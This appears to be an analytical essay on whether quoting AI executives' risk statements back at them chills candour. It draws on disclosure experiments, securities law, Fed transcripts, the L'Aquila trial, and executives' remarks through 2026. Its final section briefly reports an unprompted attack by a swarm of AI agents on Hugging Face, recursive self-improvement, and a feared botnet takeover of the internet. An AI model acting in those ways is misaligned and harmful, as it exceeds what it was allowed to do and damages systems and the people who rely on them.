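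Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, looked at how individual listeners interpret vagueness. Their 158 participants in Munich played 15 rounds and earned about €15 on average. The sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and wanted the listener to guess as high as possible, while the listener wanted to guess correctly. Senders couldn't lie, but they could stay silent. In the flexible version they could also disclose any range that included the true number, and in the precise version only the number itself.

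A sender with a 2 does best in the flexible version by saying "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated listener reasons that anyone with a higher number would have raised the bottom of the range, and guesses 2. A naive listener takes the middle and guesses 3.5. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of their listeners as sophisticated and the rest as naive. When listeners in the flexible version got a range or silence, their guesses averaged about 25% of the way up the possible range, while the true numbers averaged 13%.

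So an executive who says that her company's safeguards "meet or exceed" some standard will probably leave part of her audience with too high an opinion of those safeguards, even if her statement is true. Silence has a similar effect. In the precise version of this experiment, listeners were too generous to senders who said nothing, whereas Kartik's listeners assume the worst of a silent speaker.

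Listeners improved with practice. In the flexible version, their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. But they learned the true number after every round, whereas someone who hears an executive describe her company's safeguards may not learn how good those safeguards were for years, if ever.

### Does demanding precision silence people?

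Senders disclosed something 75% of the time in the flexible version and 51.5% of the time in the precise version. This drop does not by itself show a harmful chill, because listeners' average error was slightly smaller under the precise rule, although the difference was not statistically significant. Naive listeners did significantly better with precise messages, and sophisticated listeners did slightly worse, though that difference could be chance.

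Deversi and colleagues also report a significant overall benefit from precision when they keep only the 70% of interactions in which senders behaved as the theory predicts. They argue that experienced senders would behave this way. But they formed this hypothesis after seeing the data, so this result deserves less weight than the finding that a large drop in disclosure did not measurably harm listeners overall.

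Unlike the senders in Munich, who knew the exact number, an executive doesn't know the exact chance of a catastrophe. If she says "somewhere between 5% and 40%", she may be accurately reporting what she believes, and making her choose one number would make her sound more certain than she is. Deversi and colleagues accept that vague messages can be used to express uncertainty. It is fairer to demand precision when the company has the exact figure, such as the result of a completed test.

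### Answering to an audience

People who expect to justify a judgement may also think about it differently. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. It concludes that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their opinions.

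People have to prepare for a range of objections when they don't know their audience's views, but knowing those views makes it easier to say something the audience will like. AI executives usually know roughly what investors, safety researchers and politicians want to hear. By the time critics quote an old remark, the executive has also already taken a position, so she may put her effort into defending it rather than reconsidering it.

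Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a web summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, argues that in accident investigations, performance reviews and compliance reports, people who know their audience and what it expects will give accounts designed to survive scrutiny rather than to be true. This is a much stronger claim than Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that accountability's effect depends on the conditions. Later evidence is mixed. Hall (2015) cites studies linking accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations, but also notes that it can reduce cognitive biases.

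*Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies. The effects of accountability differed considerably from those in earlier laboratory work. It sometimes led the staff to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most objectively accurate information. An advertising meeting is very different from a decision about a dangerous AI system, but the participants were professionals who answered to clients and colleagues in their jobs.

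Psychologists also distinguish between process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, where they answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging the process, and points out blind spots in that research. Judging the process suits catastrophic risk because critics may never see an outcome. If an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, critics can ask now what evidence she used and what would change her mind.

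The explanation standard is a form of process accountability because it requires executives to give their reasons. Critics could check those reasons against the evidence the company had when it made the decision. Prat's warning about watching an expert's choices doesn't count against this standard, because the employer in his model never hears the expert's reasons.

### Looking for the chilling effect itself

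Bedi (2021), in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect*, tested the claim that restrictions chill speech, which courts had relied on for decades with little empirical support. He studied restrictions like those social media platforms place on users, analysed the text people wrote, and concluded that worries about a chilling effect are overstated in that setting. He also discusses the possibility that restrictions make speech more civil and exchanges more robust.

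His study is a useful reason not to treat the chilling effect as obvious, but it's weaker evidence about AI executives. Text analysis measures what people wrote, so it can miss people who chose to write nothing or who said the same thing in private. Platform rules also mostly target abusive or otherwise objectionable posts, and users can often read them in advance. An executive who describes when she would halt training can't know how critics will interpret her statement in two years. Schauer's theory predicts more caution when speakers face that kind of uncertainty.

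More civil speech might even be a symptom of the effect. Under the conformity theory Penney favours, people who fear disapproval adjust what they say to fit social norms. Their posts could become politer because they dropped only the insults, or because they also dropped an unpopular opinion. Only the second is a loss of legitimate speech, and a measure of civility alone would not distinguish the two cases.

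Penney has also found some evidence of people holding back. According to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, Schauer wrote in 1978 that the behavioural assumptions behind chilling effects were "most likely unprovable", but Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance gave researchers a natural experiment. In a 2016 study, Penney found a statistically significant fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics after the revelations. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that argues against surveillance, and the study concerns people reading under government surveillance rather than speaking in front of critics, but it is some evidence that chilling effects can be real.

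### How far students can stand in for executives

Students are reasonable stand-ins for many of the people who listen to executives, because a podcast audience is probably no better than Munich students at working out why a speaker chose a vague phrase. Regulators and large investors should be harder to mislead because they can hire analysts.

The students in these experiments are less convincing stand-ins for the executives. Deversi and colleagues expect professional marketers to be good at deciding what to disclose, and well-paid attorneys to be good at advising clients on it. With such help, an executive should find a usefully vague phrase more reliably than a student who has had 15 rounds to practise. She also has more to lose from an outright lie. The experiments may therefore understate how vague she would be, even if no critic ever quotes her.

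How the promise experiments apply to executives is less clear. A student in Santa Barbara gave up $4 by choosing to roll, and the choice was hers alone. An executive who stops training might give up her company's lead over a rival, and she would have to persuade directors and investors who never promised anything. That suggests promises bind executives less than students. But the experiments removed the effect of reputation by keeping players anonymous and never pairing them twice. An executive deals with the same journalists, regulators and employees for years, so concern for her reputation could make her promises more binding.

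The biggest gap is that none of the experiments on promises or vagueness let listeners fine a speaker for breaking her word, or let circumstances change after she gave it, so they can't show how large a penalty has to be before sincere speakers stay silent. A closer test would let speakers announce a plan, use a random event to make some of the plans unwise, and let listeners fine anyone who departed from an announced plan. Researchers could then raise the maximum fine and count how many people who meant to follow their plans stopped announcing them. In another version, speakers could give reasons for departing from their plans before listeners decided on the fine, and some of those reasons would be false.

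## What happened when company executives, central bankers and scientists answered for their words

Nobody seems to have tested this question with an experiment, but lawmakers, courts and officials have changed how accountable some professionals are for what they say. Researchers can compare how people spoke before and after such a change, or on either side of a border where the rules differ. The executives in these studies risked lawsuits, the central bankers risked their reputations, and seven Italian disaster experts risked prison.

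### The safe harbour for company forecasts

American shareholders can sue a company whose misleading statements cost them money. An executive who forecasts a good year and then has a bad one may have to convince a court that she wasn't lying. Congress reduced this risk in 1995 with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act created a safe harbour, which protects "forward-looking statements", such as earnings projections and management's plans, from liability under certain conditions.

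A company can qualify for protection by identifying the statement as forward-looking and attaching "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome. A drug company forecasting its sales might say that the figure depends on a regulator approving a particular drug by the spring. A general reminder that the future is uncertain isn't supposed to be enough. According to Securities Law Blog, a statement is also protected if it is immaterial, or if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

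A rule that depends on what the speaker knew is close to the truthfulness standard, but the defence based on cautionary language may be more lenient. Horwich argues in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that meaningful cautions are a complete defence, even if the plaintiff alleges that the executive knew her projection was false. If he is right, investors should trust the list of risks more than the forecast it accompanies.

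The protection has gaps that matter to AI companies. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits it to companies that file regular reports under federal securities law and certain people connected with them, so it generally leaves out private companies. The section also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells its shares to the public, so the protection doesn't cover what an AI company preparing to list tells investors about the offering.

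A private company may still have an older defence that judges developed, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), private companies can use it too, but they generally must have included sufficient cautionary language and not intended to deceive investors.

### Did executives forecast more once it was safer?

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical firms. Significantly more of them issued earnings and sales forecasts after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, and the average number of forecasts rose. An earlier version, which Newswise reported, covered 547 firms and compared 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. The Securities and Exchange Commission had concluded a year earlier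 that the law made little difference.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the Act applied across the whole country at once. These were also good years for technology companies, and executives with good news may want to share it regardless of the law. De la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin note that the increase was larger among firms that had faced more legal risk beforehand. This is consistent with fear of lawsuits having held forecasts back, but the firms facing the most legal risk may also have been the ones whose prospects changed fastest.

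Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002), in *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure*, compared earnings forecasts in the United States and Canada, where shareholders sued much less often. Canadian managers issued forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more precise and longer-term. This suggests that lawsuits may make speakers vaguer as well as quieter. But the two countries differ in more than securities law, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lawsuits.

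American managers in the same study were relatively more likely to forecast when earnings were falling. The threat of lawsuits can encourage executives to speak as well as discourage them, because shareholders who buy stock while a company is hiding a terrible quarter have grounds to complain. An executive can reduce that risk by releasing the bad news early.

Later work by Houston and colleagues suggests that this motive can outweigh the fear of making a forecast. In 1999 a federal appeals court made shareholder suits harder to bring in the Ninth Circuit, a group of western states that includes California. Companies there then made fewer forecasts relative to similar companies elsewhere, though they should have made more if lawsuits mainly discourage forecasts. In 2007 the Supreme Court set a more uniform national standard, which undid the Ninth Circuit's tougher one, and the American Accounting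 Association reports that forecasts from companies there became more likely again.

This is a stronger design than a national before-and-after comparison. To study the 1999 ruling, the researchers matched 467 Ninth Circuit companies with an equal number of outside firms and followed them for four years before and after it, according to the American Accounting Association. Many of the Ninth Circuit companies were technology firms that went through the dot-com crash during those years, a difference that matching reduces but may not remove.

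The results conflict less than they first seem to. Shareholder suits can penalise executives both for forecasts that turn out badly and for withholding bad news. Making suits easier strengthens both penalties, so whether executives say more or less depends on which one worries them more.

### What companies did after shareholders sued

Most of this research compares companies that faced a higher or lower threat of being sued. In *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) instead studied what firms disclosed after shareholders sued them, using 827 class actions over disclosure filed between 1996 and 2005. They found no evidence that the firms gave investors more or better information afterwards, and consistent evidence that they gave less. The safe harbour was in force throughout this period, so it evidently didn't reassure these executives enough.

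Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepts that sued firms disclosed less, and less precisely, but questions how much we can learn from this. Shareholders tend to sue after something has gone wrong, and a company in trouble may forecast less because its managers no longer know what next year will look like. Accounting researchers also disagree about whether disclosure falls after a suit. Some have found that many managers who had given no earnings guidance started giving it after they were sued. Even where disclosure did fall, some of the lost forecasts may have been optimistic projections that executives didn't believe.

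Executives can respond to legal risk by adding warnings as well as by dropping forecasts. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) examines the cautionary language that companies used under the safe harbour. Firms at greater risk of litigation included more of it, updated it more from year to year and made it easier to read, so at least some of these warnings were more than boilerplate. Firms added cautions when the risk rose but didn't remove them when it fell. If AI companies behave the same way, a year of heavy public criticism could leave caveats in their executives' speech long after the criticism has ended.

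### How investors hear a scripted answer

After announcing their results, companies hold conference calls where analysts question executives. Some executives answer from a script to avoid revealing something by accident. IR Impact's *Scripted answers in conference calls may tip off investors to bad news* (2016) reports that Joshua Lee, an accounting professor, found that investors detect the lack of spontaneity and treat it as a bad sign. Analysts lower their earnings forecasts after such calls, according to Thomson Reuters, and the companies' later results do tend to be poor.

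Lee's result is a correlation. Executives probably script their answers most heavily when they have something to hide, so investors may be reacting partly to other signs of trouble in the same call. Lee also concedes, in a summary by the American Accounting Association, that an executive may do better to sound scripted than to blurt out something damaging. Scripting can therefore still be a better choice than candour, even though it makes investors suspicious.

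Vague language has a similar drawback. *Straight Talkers and Vague Talkers* studies executives who habitually use words such as "probably" and "maybe" on these calls. Investors and analysts find earnings news from these executives less informative, and their response to it is weaker and slower.

These listeners did better than the Munich students, many of whom interpreted vague messages too favorably. They are professionals with money at stake, and they see the company's actual results every quarter. People listening to AI executives talk about catastrophe rarely get such feedback, so they probably penalize vague or scripted answers less.

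### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, has 19 members and meets eight times a year behind closed doors. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) recount in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that staff taped the meetings from the 1970s onwards to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff later erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing up a nearly verbatim transcript and filing a copy.

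Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned a House committee that people wouldn't test half-formed ideas if the public could soon read them. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But the pressure grew, and the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. Members assumed that new transcripts would be published too, and the Fed made this official in February 1995.

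Researchers can therefore read what the same people said before and after they learned that outsiders would see it, which is rare. For AI executives, researchers usually have only the public remarks.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to study disagreement. Votes are a poor measure of it because members usually voted with Greenspan even when they had argued for something else. Meade had read the discussions from 1989 to 1997 and recorded 1,205 preferences, noting whether each member spoke for Greenspan's proposal or for a higher or lower rate. She and Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent after 1993. In a VoxEU column, they add that prepared statements replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions.

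The main weakness is that the economy also changed after 1993. If the right interest rate became more obvious, members would have disagreed less even without publication.

Hansen and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing newcomers with veterans. Everyone in a given meeting faces the same economy, but a newcomer has more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect her more. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, over the same four years before and after it. They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members report on conditions, often after weeks of preparation. In the policy discussion, they respond to the interest rate the chairman has just proposed.

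| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, all members | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions, all members | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers cited, all members | +53% | +45% |
| Statements, newcomers relative to veterans | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions, newcomers relative to veterans | No clear difference | −52% |
| Numbers cited, newcomers relative to veterans | +48% | +78% |

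The newcomer figures compare a member with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed. After the change, newcomers cited more data and covered more topics in the economic discussion, relative to veterans, which looks like better preparation. In the policy discussion they spoke up less often and kept to fewer topics, which looks more like an effort to fit in. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, nearly all of these differences disappeared, so newcomers weren't already drifting in this direction.

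In Prat's 2005 model, experts who want to look able copy what able experts are expected to do. This predicts the conformity but not the extra preparation. Hansen and colleagues tried to compare the two effects by measuring influence, meaning how well the topics a member raised predicted what her colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, talked about later. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

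That conclusion deserves some caution, because a newcomer who had learned to guess what Greenspan would want to discuss next might also score as influential, whether or not she was right. The evidence on dissent is also weaker than the evidence on questions and interruptions. Hansen and colleagues used software to estimate, from the topics each member chose, how likely she was to be dissenting. By this estimate, newcomers dissented a little less than veterans after 1993, but dissent across the whole committee did not clearly change. When they used Meade's hand-made record instead, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

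The closest parallel at an AI company is an internal meeting or email thread that a lawsuit might later make public. If people who expect this react as Fed officials did, they will come better prepared and ask fewer awkward questions. Fewer questions could seriously hurt safety decisions, because a junior researcher's half-formed worry may be the first sign of a problem.

Fed members also had few other places to talk. Open-government rules discourage the full committee from settling matters before meetings, although Greenspan did visit the governors individually beforehand. AI executives face no such rules and can talk privately by phone.

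### The L'Aquila earthquake

In January 2009 a series of small earthquakes began near L'Aquila in central Italy. They continued for months, and a local man who wasn't a scientist started making his own predictions, as EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) recounts. The government's Civil Protection Department called its expert commission on major risks to a meeting on March 31.

A few hours before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, recorded a television interview. He said scientists had told him that "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", meaning that small tremors release strain that might otherwise cause a large earthquake. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* notes that the interview aired after the meeting, so viewers could easily have taken it for the experts' conclusion.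 Earthquake experts later said the claim had no validity, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

On April 6 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. They argued that 29 of the dead would have gone outside that night if the experts hadn't reassured them. AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) reports that the prosecution's complaint was about "disastrous reassurance". Much of the outcry abroad nevertheless treated the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake.

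In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years each. In a 943-page explanation, he blamed them for taking part uncritically in a "media operation" that the head of Civil Protection had ordered (Physics World). In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two years (Science Media Centre, *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*). A year later Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

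The courts applied manslaughter law but eventually reached roughly the result that a truthfulness standard would have produced. De Bernardinis had credited scientists with a conclusion before their commission had met, and critics could have objected to that even if no earthquake had followed. The six experts had made uncertain judgements in a meeting. But it took more than two years for an appeal court to draw that distinction. Until then, any Italian scientist deciding whether to advise the government had to assume that a court might never draw it.

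### Silence and false alarms

The day after the verdict, the commission's president, Luciano Maiani, resigned, as did two other members and a senior Civil Protection official. Maiani said the ruling made it impossible to work in a "calm and efficient" way (Claims Journal (2012)). One of the convicted scientists said colleagues were telling him that nobody wanted to join commissions any more. A lawyer for another defendant predicted instead that Italy would now have continuous alarms (both remarks in Barga News).

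On January 31, 2013, during a week of tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, a mayor evacuated a town centre. The alarm spread to neighbouring towns, and thousands of people followed advice to sleep in cars or emergency shelters. No major earthquake came. The head of Civil Protection called the alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman said that scientists who put a risk somewhere between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero (BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*).

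This evidence comes from one night in one valley, and the people explaining it led a department whose former deputy head had just been convicted. There were other possible causes. The president of Italy's geophysics institute thought that officials had garbled the scientists' message in passing it along, and residents had phone apps that alerted them to tremors too small to feel. Better advice could in principle also explain more warnings, but Thomas Jordan, who chaired an international commission that recommended improvements to risk communication in October 2009, said that to his knowledge Civil Protection had not adopted them (Science in the Net's *Risk communication, Anglo-Saxon lessons*).

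The only data over time come from a different disaster, a flash flood that killed four people in Vibo Valentia, in southern Italy, in the summer of 2006. Forecasters had issued no alert. Prosecutors pursued ten defendants, including a senior Civil Protection official. In 2009 a judge dismissed the charges against the forecasters because the weather models hadn't predicted the storm. *The legal status of Uncertainty* (Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues, 2011) compares the number of weather alerts in Italy over those years with the number of episodes of very heavy rain.

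| Year | Alerts | Episodes of very heavy rain | Share of alerts counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 65% |

Alerts more than doubled, and the number counted as false rose from 20 to 85. Altamura and colleagues attribute this to fear of prosecution, and they worry that people will stop heeding the alerts.

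The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Italy's regions had only gained full control over these alerts in September 2005, so forecasters were still learning a new system, and 2009 also had more heavy rain than 2006. Altamura and colleagues say that four years of data is not robust, and part of their funding came through an agreement with the Civil Protection Department. The false-alert shares are also rough. They equal alerts minus episodes, divided by alerts, which is right only if every episode had its own alert, and the Vibo Valentia flood didn't have one.

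A simple calculation shows why the threat of prosecution might produce both resignations and false alarms. Suppose an official must either warn or reassure the public, and call the chance of disaster p. If he reassures people and disaster strikes, he suffers a penalty L. If he warns them and nothing happens, he suffers a smaller penalty F, perhaps some ridicule and a bill for the evacuation. He does better to warn whenever p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means whenever p is above

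F / (F + L)

If a scientist expects failing to warn of a disaster to hurt him nine times as much as a false alarm, he warns when the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If the threat of prison makes it 99 times as much, he warns when the chance exceeds 1%. Both warnings are honest, but the second tells the public much less.

Punishing reassurance tends to lead people who have to speak to raise false alarms and everyone else to stay quiet. An official with a legal duty to protect people can't avoid liability through silence. Under Italian criminal law, as Altamura and colleagues explain, failing to prevent an event that one has a duty to prevent counts as causing it, so he issues more alerts. A university scientist who sits on a commission voluntarily can leave, and she then faces no penalty whatever happens.

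This may also explain the conflicting results on company forecasts, since a listed company's executive is only partly free to stay silent. She doesn't have to forecast earnings, but she has to publish results, and shareholders may sue if they think she hid bad ones.

### What AI executives answer for

| Speaker | What brought the penalty | Form of the penalty | Could the speaker avoid it by keeping quiet? |
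|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive | A misleading forecast, or bad news that came out late | Shareholder lawsuit | Only in part |
| Fed policymaker | Remarks that made the speaker look unprepared or mistaken | Loss of reputation, after a five-year delay | Hardly, since all members take part in the discussion |
| Italian official with a duty to warn | Reassurance, or no alert, before a disaster | Criminal trial | No |
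| Italian scientist on a commission | Apparent reassurance before a disaster | Criminal trial | Yes, by resigning |
| AI executive | A stated plan that the company later drops, or an estimate that later looks insincere | Criticism from the press, staff and campaigners | Mostly |

L'Aquila is the most alarming of these cases but probably the least useful for predicting how AI executives will react to being quoted, because a hostile article is a much milder penalty than a six-year prison sentence. The Italian experts also got into trouble for playing danger down, whereas AI executives who worry aloud about catastrophe are talking it up. If critics punished only false reassurance, the L'Aquila calculation suggests that executives who kept talking would give more warnings, some of them exaggerated.

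Critics also quote conditional plans such as "we would stop training if our tests showed X". The safe harbour is the best guide for these because it covers plans as well as projections. A company doesn't lose its protection just because it abandons a plan. It stays protected if it gave specific cautions at the time, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Congress was responding to much the same complaint that AI executives now make, and it chose something close to a truthfulness standard, with extra protection for speakers who state conditions in advance. California's SB 53 has its own exception for statements made in good faith.

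None of these studies tests a pledge standard. Rogers and Van Buskirk's study comes closest, since the companies in their sample seem to have cut back on statements that shareholders could later use against them. Those companies had been sued, though, and an executive who has only been criticized on social media may not change what she says at all.

Whether AI executives can stay silent may matter more than the size of the penalty. Critics could reduce the advantage of silence by asking the head of every leading company the same question, such as what test result would make the company stop training, and publishing who declined to answer. An executive who answered clearly might still have her answer quoted back to her in two years, but rivals who declined would face criticism too.

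## What AI executives have said in public about catastrophic risk since 2023

Critics have been quoting AI executives' remarks back at them for more than three years. If this discourages frank talk, the public record should show signs of it. Altman sounded much less worried in 2025 than he had in 2023. But most other leaders of large AI companies didn't change in the same way, and by September 2026 Altman was agreeing with a rival that the industry needed to control its pace.

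### Altman's change of tone

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among its signatories.

Altman also testified to the Senate that month and urged lawmakers to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. Much of his written testimony was calmer than the statement he signed. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described how OpenAI handled privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He wrote that the benefits of the tools it had released "vastly outweigh the risks". He did mention that an outside group had tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model,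 could carry out certain actions autonomously.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Most of his four-page testimony, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), was about benefits, investment and the need for more infrastructure. He acknowledged that human-level AI would create "new risk areas" and said that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly for that reason. But he believed "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude".

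The Future of Life Institute cites a *Washington Post* report for his remark that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The remark isn't in this prepared text, so he presumably made it while answering questions.

Altman went from recommending licensing in 2023 to calling it "disastrous." That is a large reversal of policy advice, but he had never promised to keep recommending licensing. Listeners could reasonably ask what changed his mind, and the explanation standard would require only that he answer. His two written statements differ less than his policy advice, since both put the benefits first.

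In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote that he expected a period of extremely fast AI progress to feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society "adapts quickly". Ten years earlier he had said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". The Future of Life Institute concluded in November 2025 that he "appears to have tempered his warnings".

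The same month, OpenAI published a statement that was blunter than its chief executive's essay. The company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic", asked whether the whole field should slow down at some point, and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. Official company statements are more scripted than personal essays, but this one included a condition for deployment, which a company afraid of being quoted would be expected to cut.

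### The leaders of other companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that grades AI companies, and one indicator covers how openly each company and its leaders talk about extreme risks. Each entry gives a short verdict and some quotations. These are the main changes between the two editions of 2025:

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company and its leaders raise extreme risks regularly and proactively | Same verdict, plus an October statement by Amodei about speaking honestly on risks and benefits |
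| OpenAI | The company and its leaders sometimes discuss them; Altman sounds more optimistic | Altman appears to have tempered his warnings; the company calls the risks potentially catastrophic |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders discuss them regularly, Google's don't | Same verdict, plus updates to DeepMind's safety framework that cover "rogue AI" |
| Meta | The company and its leaders rarely address them | No new evidence |
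| xAI | The company doesn't discuss them, but Musk does | Same verdict, plus a new warning from Musk |
| DeepSeek | The company and its leaders don't discuss them | Researchers and policy staff increasingly do |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | The company doesn't discuss them, but its leaders have signed warnings | The chief executive has also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |

These verdicts are too vague to measure a decline. "Sometimes" could mean five warnings a year or fifty. In July the institute called Altman's recent tone "notably more optimistic", but in November its recap of the same period called him "slightly more optimistic". The institute also includes remarks that aren't about catastrophe, such as Amodei's prediction that AI may eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. It also has firm views about what executives should say, since it issued the call to prohibit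 superintelligence that Z.ai's chief executive signed.

Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in a January 2026 essay by Amodei. The count shows that he likes the phrase, but not whether he is becoming more or less frank. Yearly counts of how often each executive gives a probability, names a condition or describes a plan would be much more useful.

Despite its limits, the index is enough to show that not every executive shifted as Altman did. Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two to three years, and in 2025 he was still talking about threats to "the lives of millions of people". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

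The period covered by his bioweapons forecast ended in the summer of 2026, and it's hard to say whether he was right. Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic's own tests hadn't settled the question by early 2026. Apparently, critics may not have much to quote even after a forecast's deadline has passed.

Hassabis compared AI to climate change in October 2023 and said that the world couldn't risk the same delay in responding. In 2025 he called the prospect of AI systems deceiving people "incredibly dangerous". His boss, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, told a summit in Paris that year that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Hassabis has kept giving warnings even though he works for a subsidiary of a listed company and his boss prefers to talk about opportunity.

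Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. He told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone. In 2024, by then running his own AI company, he put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%. In 2025 he said that AI, rather than humans, would be in charge in the long term.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has consistently sounded less worried about catastrophic risk. He said in 2024 that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having very powerful AI, and he called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". He accepted that it made sense for worried people to focus on bioweapons. Because he never gave warnings of catastrophe, critics can't have frightened him into stopping, and he may just be saying what he thinks.

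### The warnings of 2026

Amodei's warnings became longer and more specific in 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his 38-page January essay warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. In June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that he wanted governments to have the power to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous model.

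Then in September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they made their models more capable. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. He wrote that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

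He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Executives who are afraid of being quoted don't usually publish forecasts like this. He called it a worry and used the word "could", so an uneventful year wouldn't refute him, but critics can still bring it up in September 2027.

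Amodei also explained why he hadn't wanted a slowdown earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. This is roughly what the explanation standard requires. An opponent can dispute his reason, for instance by arguing that a pause in 2023 would have given governments time to prepare.

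Three of Dario Amodei's competitors quickly supported him. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, although he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also names Hassabis as a supporter and reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

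Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout this period, published its prospectus on October 26. Nolan reports that the company warned in it that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Amodei's reputation is among the risk factors. So is the possibility that employees who joined for the safety mission will lose trust in management if they think the company is falling short, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

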